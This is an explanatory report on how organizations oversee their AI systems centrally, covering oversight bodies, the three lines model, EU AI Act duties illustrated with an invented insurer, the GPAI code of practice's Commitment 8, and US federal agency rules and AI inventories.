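# How an organization can oversee all its AI systems consistently: the oversight body, its reviews and the law

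## What it means to oversee AI across a whole organization

Organizational oversight of AI means keeping track of the AI systems an organization uses, deciding which may run and on what terms, and checking on them afterwards. Banks, hospitals and ministries now run dozens or hundreds of such systems. They build some and buy others, and a fair number come in updates to software the staff already had. Many organizations have given this work to an oversight body, meaning any internal committee or office that reviews AI systems across the whole organization.

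The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines "AI system" broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the term covers any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both a chatbot and a model that sets insurance premiums meet that definition. One organization can therefore own systems that have almost nothing in common, and someone has to be accountable for all of them.

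### Watching one system and governing all of them

People use "human oversight" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a person called an overseer watches what one system produces and can correct it, override it or switch it off. In the wide sense, an organization keeps track of all its AI systems, names somebody responsible for each, and holds them to a common standard. Doing one well does not guarantee the other. A diligent committee can approve a tool whose overseer has no time to read its output. Some systems may also have no overseer assigned, however attentive the overseers of the other systems are.

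In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) start with oversight of a single system and then broaden the scope. They define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count as an overseer if nobody gave her the role, the training or the authority. Oversight is effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, so naming an overseer is not enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

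Gaube and colleagues' main example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and radiologists or emergency doctors read the flags and decide what to do. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight for this task. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. For example, a radiologist sees that the tool has flagged a nonexistent bleed, judges this a risk to the patient, overrides the tool and corrects the report. Systemic oversight covers many cases together. For instance, a system designer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and eventually retrains the tool. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a compliance officer reads patients' reports and orders a retraining.

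People in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Sometimes the right intervention is to pass the problem to another layer. For example, a clinical safety officer at the hospital may notice a pattern in the false alarms, and a governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report to the vendor. One person can hold several of these roles.

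Gaube and colleagues also describe a hiring case in which an AI tool scores applicants' recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio produces poor transcripts, which can lower the score, and the effect is worse for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager who checks one applicant sees only one bad transcript, so someone has to compare whole groups of applicants to see that the scores disadvantage one of them.

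All of this concerns one system at a time. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing the layers down, which teams of co-authors filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The results differ in which layers they consider, which points they address and how much detail they give. Gaube and colleagues kept these differences to show that the template is flexible, but that flexibility makes it hard for an organization to compare its systems. An organization with 110 systems and up to three layers for each would have as many as 330 arrangements to track, and each department would write up its own in a different style.

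### An invented insurer, as provider and deployer

Take an insurer, invented for illustration, that sells health and life policies in the EU and knows of 110 AI systems in its own offices. What the law expects of it depends first on where each system came from. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, as the European Commission text makes clear, so a company can become a provider without selling anything to anyone. Four of the invented insurer's systems give an idea of the spread:

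| System | Who made it | Who uses it | The invented insurer's role | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | An outside vendor | Human resources | Deployer | Yes (recruitment) |
| Health-insurance pricing model | Its own actuaries | Underwriting | Provider and deployer | Yes (health-insurance pricing) |
| Customer chatbot | Its own IT department, on a language model from a vendor | Customer service | Provider and deployer | No, while it only answers general questions |
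| Coding assistant | An outside vendor | Software engineers | Deployer | No |

An organization is still responsible for the AI tools it buys. *Regulatory Framework Applicable to AI Systems in the Insurance Sector*, a 2024 factsheet by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, states that a third-party AI system may count as outsourcing under Solvency II, the EU's main body of insurance law. It adds that insurers remain fully responsible for their Solvency II obligations when they outsource.

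The Act attaches its main duties to classes of system it calls high-risk, but these don't include every system that can harm people. Among the insurance examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that predicts a group's medical costs and turns the figure into a premium is high-risk. A system that checks whether a health-insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay on it, is not, though a refused claim may hurt a customer more than an expensive premium would. The boundary was still unsettled in July 2026, when *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarized European actuaries' comments on the Commission's draft guidelines and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act itself. An organization that reviewed only its high-risk systems would miss both the claims tool and the coding assistant,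 which may be writing parts of the pricing model.

### The three lines

Provider and deployer are an organization's roles towards regulators and customers. Internally, large organizations commonly divide the work into three lines, a scheme that spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The current version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), which updated its paper in September 2024. People in the first line deliver the organization's products and services and manage the risks of doing so. People in the second line provide expertise on risk, and monitor and challenge the first line's work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and answers to the board.

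At the invented insurer, the first line includes the human resources staff who run the CV-screening tool and the actuaries who built the pricing model. The oversight body belongs to the second line, alongside compliance and risk management. Internal auditors check whether the oversight body does its job. Under the IIA scheme, managing risk remains part of the first line's work, so the actuaries still answer for the pricing model after the oversight body has approved it. To stay independent, auditors do not give assurance on anything they are or recently were responsible for, so an auditor who votes on the oversight body cannot audit its decisions.

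These lines describe how far a person is from the business, whereas the layers of Gaube and colleagues describe what that person watches. The actuary who looks into a single odd quote and the actuary who tests the pricing model's accuracy every quarter work in different layers but in the same line.

The scheme is popular. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, of whom 88 percent had adopted it (96 percent in financial institutions). However, Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk. Critics say that nobody is really in charge when several people are, and that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show. The second criticism seems especially apt for AI. If human resources describes its CV-screening tool as a search function, the oversight body may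 never learn that the tool ranks people.

### When each department decides for itself

When an organization leaves the judgment to its departments, they tend to answer the same question differently. The evidence for this is consistent, though it comes mostly from interviews. There is still a case for leaving the judgment to departments, because their staff know the work and a central committee can become a bottleneck.

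Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, spent a year from June 2024 examining a multinational with more than 50 business units. A group-wide charter committed all the units to principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, but some measured fairness when they evaluated a model and others looked only at performance. Marketing, forecasting and customer service often worked with different risk thresholds. High-risk projects often had no single path for escalation, and a unit that had an incident might deal with it without telling anyone outside the unit. More than half of the deployed systems were developed jointly at group level, so two units could well have run much the same system under different safeguards. The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, without access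 to code or system data, so they could not determine how much harm the uneven practice caused.

Written guidelines do not guarantee consistent use of AI either. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people at the Nordic broadcaster TV 2, where employees interpreted the general AI guidelines differently. One pitch for a television show included an AI-generated picture of a house at the edge of a forest, a location that did not exist. The head of content development, who described the pitch, thought such pictures could leave people feeling deceived. One software team wrote its own local rules but remained divided over them. After a production fault that people linked to AI-generated code, some of the team's developers became reluctant to review code they suspected was also AI-generated.

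Often nobody is in a position to notice such differences. Of six officials at German public agencies interviewed for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), only one could point to an AI-specific governance body with formal authority. A bank in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) is at the other extreme, with a policy that requires every AI system to have a human in the loop, meaning a person involved in its operation. That rule is at least uniform, but it doesn't distinguish between a coding assistant and a model that decides on loans.

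Moving every decision into one office would not by itself make the decisions consistent. Organizations expect their professionals to treat identical cases similarly, according to *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016). Researchers test this with a noise audit, in which they give several people the same case and compare the answers. In one audit at an insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55 percent. For claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims, it was 43 percent. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 percent. A reviewer, the person who assesses a system for the oversight body, makes a similar expert judgment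 when deciding whether a CV-screening tool is fair enough to use, and has far fewer past cases to go by than an underwriter does.

### Coverage, equal treatment and stability

"Consistent" oversight can mean three things, and an organization may manage one of them and miss the others.

Coverage means that the oversight body sees every system. For this it needs an inventory, a list of all the organization's AI systems with an owner and a purpose for each. The invented insurer can calculate what share of its 110 known systems it has reviewed, but not what share of all its systems, because it doesn't know how many are missing from the inventory. If a branch office signs up for a free tool that summarizes medical letters and tells nobody, the oversight body won't review the tool, however good its review standard is.

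Equal treatment means that similar AI systems get similar verdicts. *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, in The Conversation, uses underwriting as an example of a system that should speak with "one voice", and the same applies to reviews of AI systems. A coding assistant and a health-insurance pricing model deserve different amounts of attention, but the reasoning behind their reviews should be consistent. If the CV-screening tool must pass a test for differences between groups because its errors could keep people from getting a job, then the pricing model needs a comparable test, or somebody has to write down why it doesn't. Some variation is legitimate, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues accept, because units in different countries face different laws and customers. Equal treatment also doesn't prove good judgment, since a committee that approves everything without scrutiny treats all its systems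 alike.

Stability over time means that a verdict depends on the system, not on when reviewers looked at it. Reviewers who are short of time or have just been through an incident can unintentionally change their standards. But an old verdict holds only if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the invented insurer approves its customer chatbot in March, and the vendor replaces the underlying language model in June. The approval on file then describes a chatbot that is no longer in use.

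## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep assessing its risks throughout the system's life, so an out-of-date assessment of the invented insurer's health-insurance pricing model can be a legal problem. An out-of-date approval for the insurer's chatbot does not in itself break the Act.

Most of the Act's duties apply to one high-risk system at a time, and they differ for providers and deployers. Many high-risk classes are uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. Others involve products covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

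### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force six days before the original date. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what the regulation added to the Act and deleted from it.

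The amendment did not suspend obligations already in force, and the transparency rules generally apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by Steptoe, another law firm. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, except for a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

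If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. This rule applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy, so a vendor can go on selling new copies of an unchanged CV-screening tool in 2028 without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

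For the invented insurer, this makes the pricing model's change history legally important. Suppose the actuaries put the model into service in 2025 and refit it every January on new claims data. It isn't obvious whether the January 2028 refit counts as a significant change of design, and the actuaries may regard it as routine and not think to ask. If it does count, the insurer must meet all the requirements described below for that model.

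### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a documented process that lasts for the whole life of the AI system. The provider first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates how serious those risks are, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an underwriter might use the pricing model on a type of policy it was never built for. Once the system is in use, the provider adds any risks found in the monitoring data, and it takes measures against all the identified risks.

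The provider should first design out risks where technically feasible, then control those it can't design out, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, which largely excludes problems such as an overworked underwriting department.

The risk that remains after all this must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't set a number for acceptable risk, but it requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The hypothetical insurer's actuaries must therefore write down what counts as a pass before they see the results. Two teams in one company could still set quite different thresholds for similar harms and both satisfy Article 9.

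Article 14 concerns human oversight in the narrow sense. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building measures into it or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
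- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 14 is mostly a rule about how AI systems are designed, and research on whether people can oversee them effectively in practice is mixed. A vendor can supply a CV-screening tool with clear explanations and an override button, but the recruiter may still lack the time to use either.

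Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for only one use, remote biometric identification. This means recognizing people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify these people. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

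Article 17, on quality management, is the part of the Act closest to organizational oversight. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures on thirteen matters, including design control, testing, data management, record-keeping and communication with authorities. The thirteenth is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve. Smaller providers can have less elaborate policies and procedures, but they must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires.

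If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with that law counts as having a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. This should cover insurers, since Solvency II includes governance rules. The invented insurer could then build on its existing governance for the pricing model, but it would still need the three excepted parts.

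Before using the model, the invented insurer must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including this one, the provider does this itself with no outside body involved, so the quality of the internal check matters a good deal. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

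### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets a shorter list of duties for deployers. The invented insurer must meet these duties for both the CV-screening tool it bought and the pricing model it built.

Deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. If a junior recruiter at the invented insurer can see that the tool has misread a CV but needs the department head's permission to move the candidate up the list, it's hard to argue that the recruiter has the necessary authority. The Act leaves open how many overseers a system needs, how long they should spend on a case and what their training should contain.

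A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A deployer must also monitor the system in operation. A financial institution again meets this duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the system.

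Deployers must keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them, unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor of the CV-screening tool hosts the logs on its own servers, the invented insurer may control very little. The insurer would be wise to agree on access to the logs in the contract, because without them it will struggle to reconstruct why the tool gave an applicant a low ranking in March.

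Some of the duties are to the people affected. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. At the invented insurer, this second duty covers job applicants and customers asking for a health-insurance quote.

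### The fundamental rights impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm, how, and what the organization will do about it. Article 27 requires only certain deployers to write one about fundamental rights. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must write one for the uses listed in Annex III, except for systems in critical infrastructure. Any deployer must write one for credit scoring and for risk assessment or pricing in life and health insurance.

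The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what specific harms they risk. It explains how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and send the results to the national authority on a standard form. The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, and must update the assessment when the information in it changes.

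Regulation 2026/1744 made this somewhat easier. European data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment for some uses of personal data. Where the two overlap, a deployer can now refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. The AI Office, the European Commission's function for supervising AI, must also provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool.

At the invented insurer, the pricing model needs this assessment, but the CV-screening tool generally doesn't, because a private employer isn't providing a public service when it recruits staff. An oversight body could still require the assessment for both for the sake of equal treatment. However, the CV-screening tool may already need a data protection impact assessment, and a second document that repeats it would add little. Extending the data protection assessment to cover discrimination in hiring is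 probably a better use of a reviewer's time.

### Monitoring, incidents and fines

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyze data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The amendment replaced a proposed binding template for the plan with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. For systems in the part of Annex III that includes insurance pricing, financial institutions may build the plan into monitoring they already do.

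Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

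Suppose that the Act's duties already apply to the pricing model, and that on 1 March 2028 a customer adviser at the invented insurer notices that it charges women more than men for the same cover. EU equal-treatment law forbids this, so it may well be a serious incident. If the company counts as aware from that day, the report is due by 16 March. If an email about the problem takes eleven days to reach someone who recognizes it, the company has four days left. Article 73 also forbids a provider to change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has told the authorities, so an actuary who wants to retrain the model at once may have to wait.

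For the CV-screening tool, the invented insurer is only the deployer. It must inform the vendor immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the vendor, the reporting rules apply to the insurer itself.

Articles 72 and 73 presumably have little practical effect before December 2027. They are outside the chapter that the amendment postponed, but they concern high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

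Article 99 sets the maximum fines, which the amendment did not change. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent for breaching the transparency rules or most duties of providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities incorrect information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps, but only for the second and third maximums.

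If the invented insurer has a turnover of €2 billion, it could in principle be fined up to €60 million for failing to give its CV-screening tool competent overseers. Member states set the actual penalties, which may also be warnings or other non-monetary measures. The 3 percent ceiling applies to breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on national law.

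### Duties that reach beyond high-risk systems

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is the Act's broadest organizational duty because it applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. The original version required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, considering people's knowledge and the context in which they use the system. The new text adds that organizations do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

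So the invented insurer must still do something to teach its software engineers about the coding assistant, but it doesn't have to show that each of them learned anything. Despite the softer wording of Article 4, Article 26 will require the people who oversee the insurer's high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

The chatbot comes under Article 50. As its provider, the invented insurer must design it so that customers learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable way. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

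A provider may conclude that a system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document that conclusion and register the system in the EU database. The amendment kept both duties but shortened the registration form, so providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. A reviewer at the invented insurer can therefore look up whether a vendor has claimed an exemption, and on which legal condition, but will have to ask the vendor for the reasoning. National authorities can demand the provider's full assessment.

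For the invented insurer's four systems, the duties come to this:

| System | Main duties of the invented insurer | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Competent overseers with authority, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants and staff | From 2 December 2027, or after a later significant design change if the tool was on the market before then |
| Health-insurance pricing model | All the provider's duties and all the deployer's, plus a fundamental rights impact assessment | From 2 December 2027, or after a later significant design change if the model was in service before then |
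| Customer chatbot | Disclosure to customers and machine-readable marking of its text | Now |
| Coding assistant | Measures to support staff literacy | Now |

### Whether the Act demands an oversight body

As worded, the EU AI Act does not require a company to oversee its AI systems centrally, so each department could look after its own. Article 17 requires an accountability framework but leaves its form to the provider. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they implement oversight measures. The impact assessment under Article 27 must describe internal governance arrangements, whatever they are.

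The Act also does not require a review of every system. The hypothetical insurer could buy its coding assistant without assessing the tool's risks and still comply. A capable manager and a lawyer might be enough for a company with only one high-risk system.

The invented insurer has 110 known AI systems, and several of its duties are difficult to meet unless somebody looks across departments. The prohibitions, for example, apply to every AI system, and one of them concerns emotion recognition in the workplace. If the vendor of a video-call tool adds a feature that infers how engaged employees feel, the insurer could break the law by switching it on. It can't be confident that none of its systems does something similar unless someone has at least glanced at each. The insurer also has to know which of its systems are high-risk before it can appoint overseers for them.

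A company's role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruiter at the invented insurer starts pasting CVs into a general writing assistant and asking for a ranking, the company may have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then need a risk management process and a conformity assessment. The recruiter is unlikely to know this, and the IT department has no reason to suspect it, because it bought a writing assistant.

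An organization also needs to coordinate its dealings with the authorities. The financial supervisor normally enforces the Act where a financial institution's use of AI is directly connected with its financial services, which covers the invented insurer's pricing model. The CV-screening tool will probably fall to a different authority, because recruitment is not a financial service. If actuaries answer one authority and human resources answers the other, the insurer may describe its oversight in two incompatible ways.

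A compliance officer could handle most of these duties without a voting committee, given a good inventory, a reporting address that staff actually use and access to senior management. The Act makes some central function hard to avoid in a large organization, but it does not establish the need for a body that can refuse a system. One argument for such a body is the uneven practice that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found when business units made their own judgments.

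### Commitment 8 of the code of practice

The EU has gone into more detail about internal responsibility for another group of companies, the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products, as the invented insurer did with the language model behind its chatbot. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the risks listed in the code include major accidents, loss of control over AI and help with weapons of mass destruction.

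The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it will meet these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Signatories may cite the code as evidence of compliance, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. These are European technical standards that the EU has published in its Official Journal.

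Commitment 8 concerns who is responsible for systemic risk inside the developer. Its first measure, Measure 8.1, distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure, provided it is appropriate to the risks:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in a large company | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board may take the lead |
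| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with managers below them | No lighter version |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities | At least one person at executive level, without the explicit bar on running those activities |
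| Assurance: telling the board whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside assurance as appropriate | The supervisory board assesses the processes periodically |

Three of these responsibilities correspond closely to the three lines. Owners are the first line, those who support and monitor are the second, and those who give assurance are the third. The remaining responsibility, which the code calls "oversight", belongs to the board or another independent body. The term can be confusing, because a company's internal oversight body usually does work closer to what the code calls "support and monitoring".

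The rule against combining these jobs is probably the most useful part. An executive with a deadline to ship a product has a reason to accept a risk assessment that is too lenient. In large companies, the code has that executive still own the risk, but a colleague with no responsibility for the product supports and monitors how it is managed. Smaller companies may not have enough executives for this, which is why the code has a lighter version for them, though they face the same conflict of interest.

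The wording is open to interpretation, with phrases such as "suitable" and "as appropriate" throughout. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), published more than a year after the code, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what developers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. The analysis starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers related law, the purpose of each rule and general principles such as proportionality. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Developers must describe their allocation of responsibilities in the safety and security framework that the code requires, so a regulator can hold them to what they wrote.

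The other two measures address problems that can make even a clear allocation of responsibilities useless. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to ensure that the people responsible get adequate staff, money, access to information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives some observable signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, staff using the internal reporting channels, and the company not retaliating against people who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities.

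The invented insurer develops no such model, so Commitment 8 doesn't bind it, but it could use the same arrangement for its pricing model. The head of underwriting would own the model's risks, and the chief risk officer, who sells no policies, would support and monitor the work through the oversight body. The head of internal audit would report to the board's risk committee on whether the arrangement works. If underwriting and risk management reported to the same executive, whose bonus depended on premium income, the insurer would have these roles, but risk management would not be independent of sales.

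## What US federal policy, bank supervision and voluntary standards require

The US government requires its own agencies to oversee their AI centrally, which the EU AI Act does not require of companies. Agencies must also publish most of their AI inventories, and congressional auditors have examined some of them closely. The agencies are therefore probably the largest public test of organization-wide rules for AI. Banks and other companies face looser expectations, and much of what they follow is voluntary.

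### What federal agencies have to do

The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage themselves, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it keeps much of the older structure.

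Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory, centrally tracks the riskiest uses and sets up a process for independent review. The two dozen or so largest agencies also need a governance board. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and its members must include people responsible for IT, cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. An agency may use an existing committee as its board.

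The memorandum tells agency heads to let trained officials accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to pick officials who answer for the program's results. It does not require the board to approve individual uses of AI. Under the three lines model, someone in the first line accepts the risk, and the chief AI officer in the second line keeps the records. This is quick, and the official probably knows the work well, but may also have requested the tool.

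Agencies list uses of AI rather than systems, so one system can appear several times. They must include uses in development, pilots, uses in operation and those they dropped since the last inventory, whether they built the AI or bought it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report each of twenty everyday uses, such as summarizing meetings and generating code, once for all their offices unless the use is high-impact. If the invented insurer were a federal agency, its coding assistant would need one line and its CV-screening tool a full entry. The inventory leaves out national security systems, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research, and the Department of Defense doesn't have to submit one.

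### The high-impact label

A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, health or access to jobs, credit or insurance. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. OMB presumes that a use is high-impact if it meets the "principal basis" test and falls into one of fifteen categories, which include medical diagnosis, screening of job applicants, decisions on benefits and much of law enforcement.

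One of the categories covers controlling health-insurance costs. An agency that ran the invented insurer's claims-checking tool might therefore have to treat it as high-impact, although it is not high-risk under the EU AI Act.

Agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test the AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice;
- write an impact assessment and keep it up to date;
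- monitor the AI for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI. The reviewer can point out gaps but has no veto. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign the assessment.

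An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. First, it can run a small, short pilot that the chief AI officer has certified, though it should still apply the practices where practicable. Second, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. Third, the agency can decide that the use isn't high-impact. If the use falls into one of the fifteen categories, an official must explain the decision to the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can reverse it.

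Agencies had 365 days to document that they had put the practices in place. After 3 April 2026, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. The EU AI Act has no comparable deadline for systems that companies already use.

### What the 2025 inventory contains

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses. The total includes planned and retired uses. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*.

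Published figures for the total's growth differ. Government Executive puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. Both baselines come from OMB, which kept adding agencies after the reporting deadline. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline, and 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January 2025. The four added agencies account for the whole difference of 376 uses: the Department of Justice with 240, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16.

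The 69 percent figure is therefore the better one, but even that overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that this was mainly because the agency had included research and development. Without NASA, the total rose by 51 percent, and some of that increase is probably also due to better reporting, as Brookings notes. An organization whose AI inventory grows by half in a year may likewise have found old systems rather than added new ones.

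The share of uses with a risk label fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. Under the Biden administration's rules, agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025 they labeled 445 as high-impact. Brookings could match a little over 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those with the old label, 175 kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a label.

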